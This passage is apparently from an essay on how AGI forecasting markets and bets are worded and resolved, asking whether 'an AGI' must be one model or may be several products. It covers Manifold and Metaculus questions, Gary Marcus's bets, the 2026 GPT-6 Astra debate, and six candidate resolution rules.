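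Neither argument would have decided the market, because its creator promised to resolve YES only if they believed that AI had reached weak AGI and most industry experts agreed. The creator expected to believe it but bet on NO because they doubted that most experts would agree. One trader asked what would happen if experts called a system weak AGI even though it definitely couldn't complete Montezuma's Revenge, but no one answered in the discussion. In a copy of the page from March 2025, traders put the chance of YES at 29%. That copy predates the market's close, so the final resolution remains unconfirmed.

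The rules of other markets specify in advance which systems may compete. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* allows any amount of scaffolding, so a forecaster made of several models with search tools would qualify. Its traders argued about whether the AI had to do better on average across all of Metaculus's questions or only half of them. Matthew Barnett and a colleague offered a bet that allows ensembles on its benchmarks. Its other conditions, listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, include a robot that unloads a dishwasher and a safety record for Tesla's self-driving software. Barnett and his colleague would lose if any two of the listed events happened by the end of 2025, even if the two systems had nothing in common.

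### A ruling that added up several products

People can also answer a question about one system by discussing several. The title of Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* refers to "an AGI". In 2025, its creator guessed that a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already sufficed.

But the creator resolved the market to that year partly because of a new GPT-based service for reviewing academic papers. The creator also liked an assistant that turned bullet points into text and described the other requirements as "variously fulfilled". AI-made podcasts probably weren't good enough to listen to, and the writing assistant was a borderline case.

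The ruling made sense for someone who wanted to know whether AI could help with their own work, but it was less faithful to the title because it gave credit for separate products and overlooked some of the weaker results. Anyone ruling on a question like this could easily read "an AGI" as "AI in general", especially if they use several products every day.

### The same list, counted in two ways

Gary Marcus has set several lists of tasks for AI, and their wording has alternated between one system and many. In a $100,000 bet offered to Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) wrote that AGI "would have to clear at least three of the following five benchmarks". His sentence uses the singular "it", which suggests that one system has to clear all three.

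A Metaculus question that appears to use the same list asks whether "more than two of Gary Marcus' proposed AI achievements" will come to pass before 2030. More than two is the same threshold as at least three, but the title doesn't require one system to achieve all three. One system could read novels, another could formalise proofs and a third could do something else on the list. Forecasters gave this a 96% chance, according to a related Metaculus question, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The 96% is therefore not a forecast of whether Musk would have won Marcus's original bet, which differs on this point and may also differ in its deadline.

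Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, leave their bet on eight of ten tasks, which refers to "AI systems" in the plural, to a panel of judges. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does. On those terms, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is about 91%:

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

A group of 54 Metaculus forecasters thought he had a 17% chance.

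Marcus also made a narrower forecast about the same ten tasks. According to the review *2025 in AI predictions*, he expected that "no single system" would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025.

Suppose one system can do three of the ten tasks, a second can do three others and a third can do two more. On a plain reading of the bet, AI systems can perform eight tasks and Brundage wins. Yet no single system can do more than three, so Marcus's narrower forecast would also be right if it ran to the same date. The bet is still open, so the judges haven't had to choose between readings, but their choice could be worth $20,000 to a charity.

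### Calling GPT-6 Astra AGI

The largest public argument about whether AGI had arrived began in September 2026. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back in a few years and conclude that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) adds that Brockman personally believed AGI had been reached but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

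OpenAI itself did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, and its official account did not use the term, according to The Next Web (2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

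That remark would do little to help resolve a question that needs the date of a particular system. It would also be hard to judge under questions that depend on an announcement. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No before any of this happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a question with stricter rules about whether a national government would declare AGI by 31 July 2026. It excludes personal opinions, casual remarks such as "this could be AGI", and statements that someone else has achieved it. If a question about companies had the same rules, Brockman's remarks probably wouldn't count. Huang's statement was definite, but it was about another company's model, though one trained on Nvidia's chips.

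Astra's most quoted score came from ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn every skill people can, with no more experience than they need. Astra did very well on efficiency, since with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had also warned when it released the games that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

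Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He doubted the ability was robust and expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria from his bet with Brundage.

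Marcus applied the list to Astra alone, which made it a single-system test. The bet would also count tasks that other systems can do, so Astra's one or two tasks are only a minimum for the bet's total.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI but then judged Astra by the bet. Forrester thinks several of the bet's tasks describe superintelligence. This objection is reasonable, since the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues compares an AI with one well-educated adult, and very few adults make major scientific discoveries. One person would probably fail to do eight of Marcus's ten tasks. But Marcus is right that Huang didn't say which definition he was using, so there was no agreed standard to move away from.

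The objection that came closest to disputing what counts as one system was about the harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts Astra's scores with the two harnesses and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Business Standard's point that the model was the same in both runs answers the headline fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol also did far worse with similar memory settings, so a good harness was not enough by itself.

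None of these critics objected that Astra was several systems. That isn't surprising, because OpenAI had presented it as a model and the disputed scores came from one model with different memory features. The objection would have been more natural if OpenAI had claimed AGI for ChatGPT as a whole, with its several models and plans. Marcus did complain that outsiders knew little about how Astra worked, and without that information they couldn't have applied the construction test.

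Business Standard also shifts from a plural definition to a singular one. It quotes OpenAI's Charter on "highly autonomous systems", then explains that "the system" must be broadly capable and able to work without constant direction. This adopts one reading of the Charter without mentioning the other.

### Earlier arguments about generality

In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an essay that uses a single model's breadth as a reason to say that AGI is already here. The essay argues that earlier systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold were each trained for a particular purpose, while training on huge amounts of writing gave language models a vast range of uses. This argument relies on the single-system idea, because a collection of specialized systems like AlphaGo and AlphaFold would lack what the essay considers new, which is one model with many uses.

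In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded the following month to a similar claim in *Nature*. They argue that researchers originally used "AGI" for systems that adapt to new situations, and that success on a fixed set of tasks doesn't establish that a system can do this. Requiring one model to pass the whole set wouldn't satisfy them, because the model could still fail at tasks outside it. They would want tests on new tasks, whether the rules allowed one system or several.

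A test based on economic effects doesn't depend on whether a combined system counts. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists think real interest rates should already reflect explosive growth if AI were about to cause it. Investors would have the same reason to expect that growth whether it came from one system or many.

### Six ways to write the requirement

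A question writer could replace "unified" with a condition that is easier to check. The table applies six candidate conditions to the five builds that might handle the student's exam page. It assumes that every build passes the listed tests, that the model with a code interpreter needs the interpreter to pass, and that no model in the last three builds could pass alone.

| Wording | One model | One model with a code interpreter | Router over three models | Ensemble with a judge | Three products |
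|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights throughout | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| One interface, and no person chooses the component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One frozen configuration for all tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Information carries over between tasks | If its context or memory lasts | If its context or memory lasts | If the software passes it on | If the members or judge receive it | No |
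| Unlisted tasks added at the end | If it can do them | If it can do them | If the router finds a model that can | If the judge gets a good answer | If the student finds a product that can |
| Separate resolutions for model, system and bundle | Model | System | System | System | Bundle |

The rule "same weights throughout" is close to the view of the critic who proposed fine-tuning GPT-5, and who regarded a neural network as unitary but an ensemble as a set of sub-systems. The rule wrongly admits a network trained only for the listed tests. It also admits a model that hands every chess position to an old-fashioned chess program, which has no learned weights. It excludes a router over general models that have different weaknesses. Worse, it might exclude a system that learns by updating its own weights. Question 3479 requires the system to learn a game, so the rule could disqualify a network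 for doing so.

The rule "one interface, and no person chooses the component" is easy for an ordinary user to check. But it admits four specialist systems behind an automatic switch, which the Metaculus clause was meant to exclude. It could also exclude a single model that answers exam questions in a chat window and plays games through a separate program.

A frozen-configuration rule would require developers to fix the weights, harness, tools and settings before the first test. This would stop a lab from using one fine-tuned copy for the Turing test and another for the game. It would still admit specialists behind a switch, because developers can freeze the switch too. It is unclear whether the three products would qualify, because the student can keep changing which app to use even if the apps stay the same. A strict version would again exclude systems that learn, so the rule should forbid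 changes made by people but allow changes the system makes to itself.

A judge could test whether information carries over by including an invented fact in the exam, such as the name of a fictional town, and asking about it during the game. The student's three products would fail unless the student relayed the name, but specialists with a shared notepad could pass. A single model with no lasting memory could fail if the tests took place on different days. This wording therefore tests whether a system has memory as much as whether it is a single system.

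Adding unlisted tasks tests generality more directly. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* uses a similar idea. Its creator worried that a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself could satisfy question 5121. The market will resolve based on whether the creator is comfortable calling the winning system AGI. A rough guide is whether anything fundamental prevents the system from running a company or developing medicines. In the copy of the page, only a handful of traders had taken part, and they gave a 76% chance that the Metaculus question would prove too weak.

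Judges would have to decide how many unlisted tasks to add and how many failures to allow. As an invented example, take a general system that can do 90% of the tasks a judge might pick, and a set of specialists that can do 30%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing under two possible rules is:

| Rule | General system | Set of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all three tasks | 0.9³ ≈ 73% | 0.3³ ≈ 3% |
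| Pass at least four of five | 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 92% | 0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 3% |

The second rule is better because it excludes the specialists just as reliably but rejects far fewer general systems. However, neither rule tests whether a system is unified. If one of the student's three products is a capable chatbot, the bundle may pass the extra tasks as well as any single system. The rules could also exclude a unified system that is weak at the tasks the judges pick.

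Separate resolutions would give one date for a model, one for any connected system and one for a bundle. The bundle date can't be later than the system date, and the system date can't be later than the model date, so a forecaster who enters them in the wrong order has misread something. The gaps between the median dates would also show how much delay forecasters expect from each version of the requirement, which the existing Metaculus questions can't show.

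This option excludes the fewest deserving systems, because each has a category. But the system category would still admit a set of specialist models with a switch that chooses between them, and the model category would still admit a network trained only for the tests. People would also have to agree on the boundaries, such as whether a model that needs a code interpreter counts as a model or a system. For question 3479, the same Atari game would currently be the unmet requirement for all three dates.

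A writer who wants only one question could combine several of these conditions. The developers would fix a configuration before the first test. Until the tests were over, no person could change it or choose between components, but the system could change itself. After the listed tests, judges would set five unlisted tasks, and the system would have to succeed on four. These rules would admit a router over capable general models and exclude the student's three products and, in most cases, a set of specialists behind a switch. They would still admit a very large collection of specialists that could handle almost anything the judges chose, and some people would object to calling that one system.
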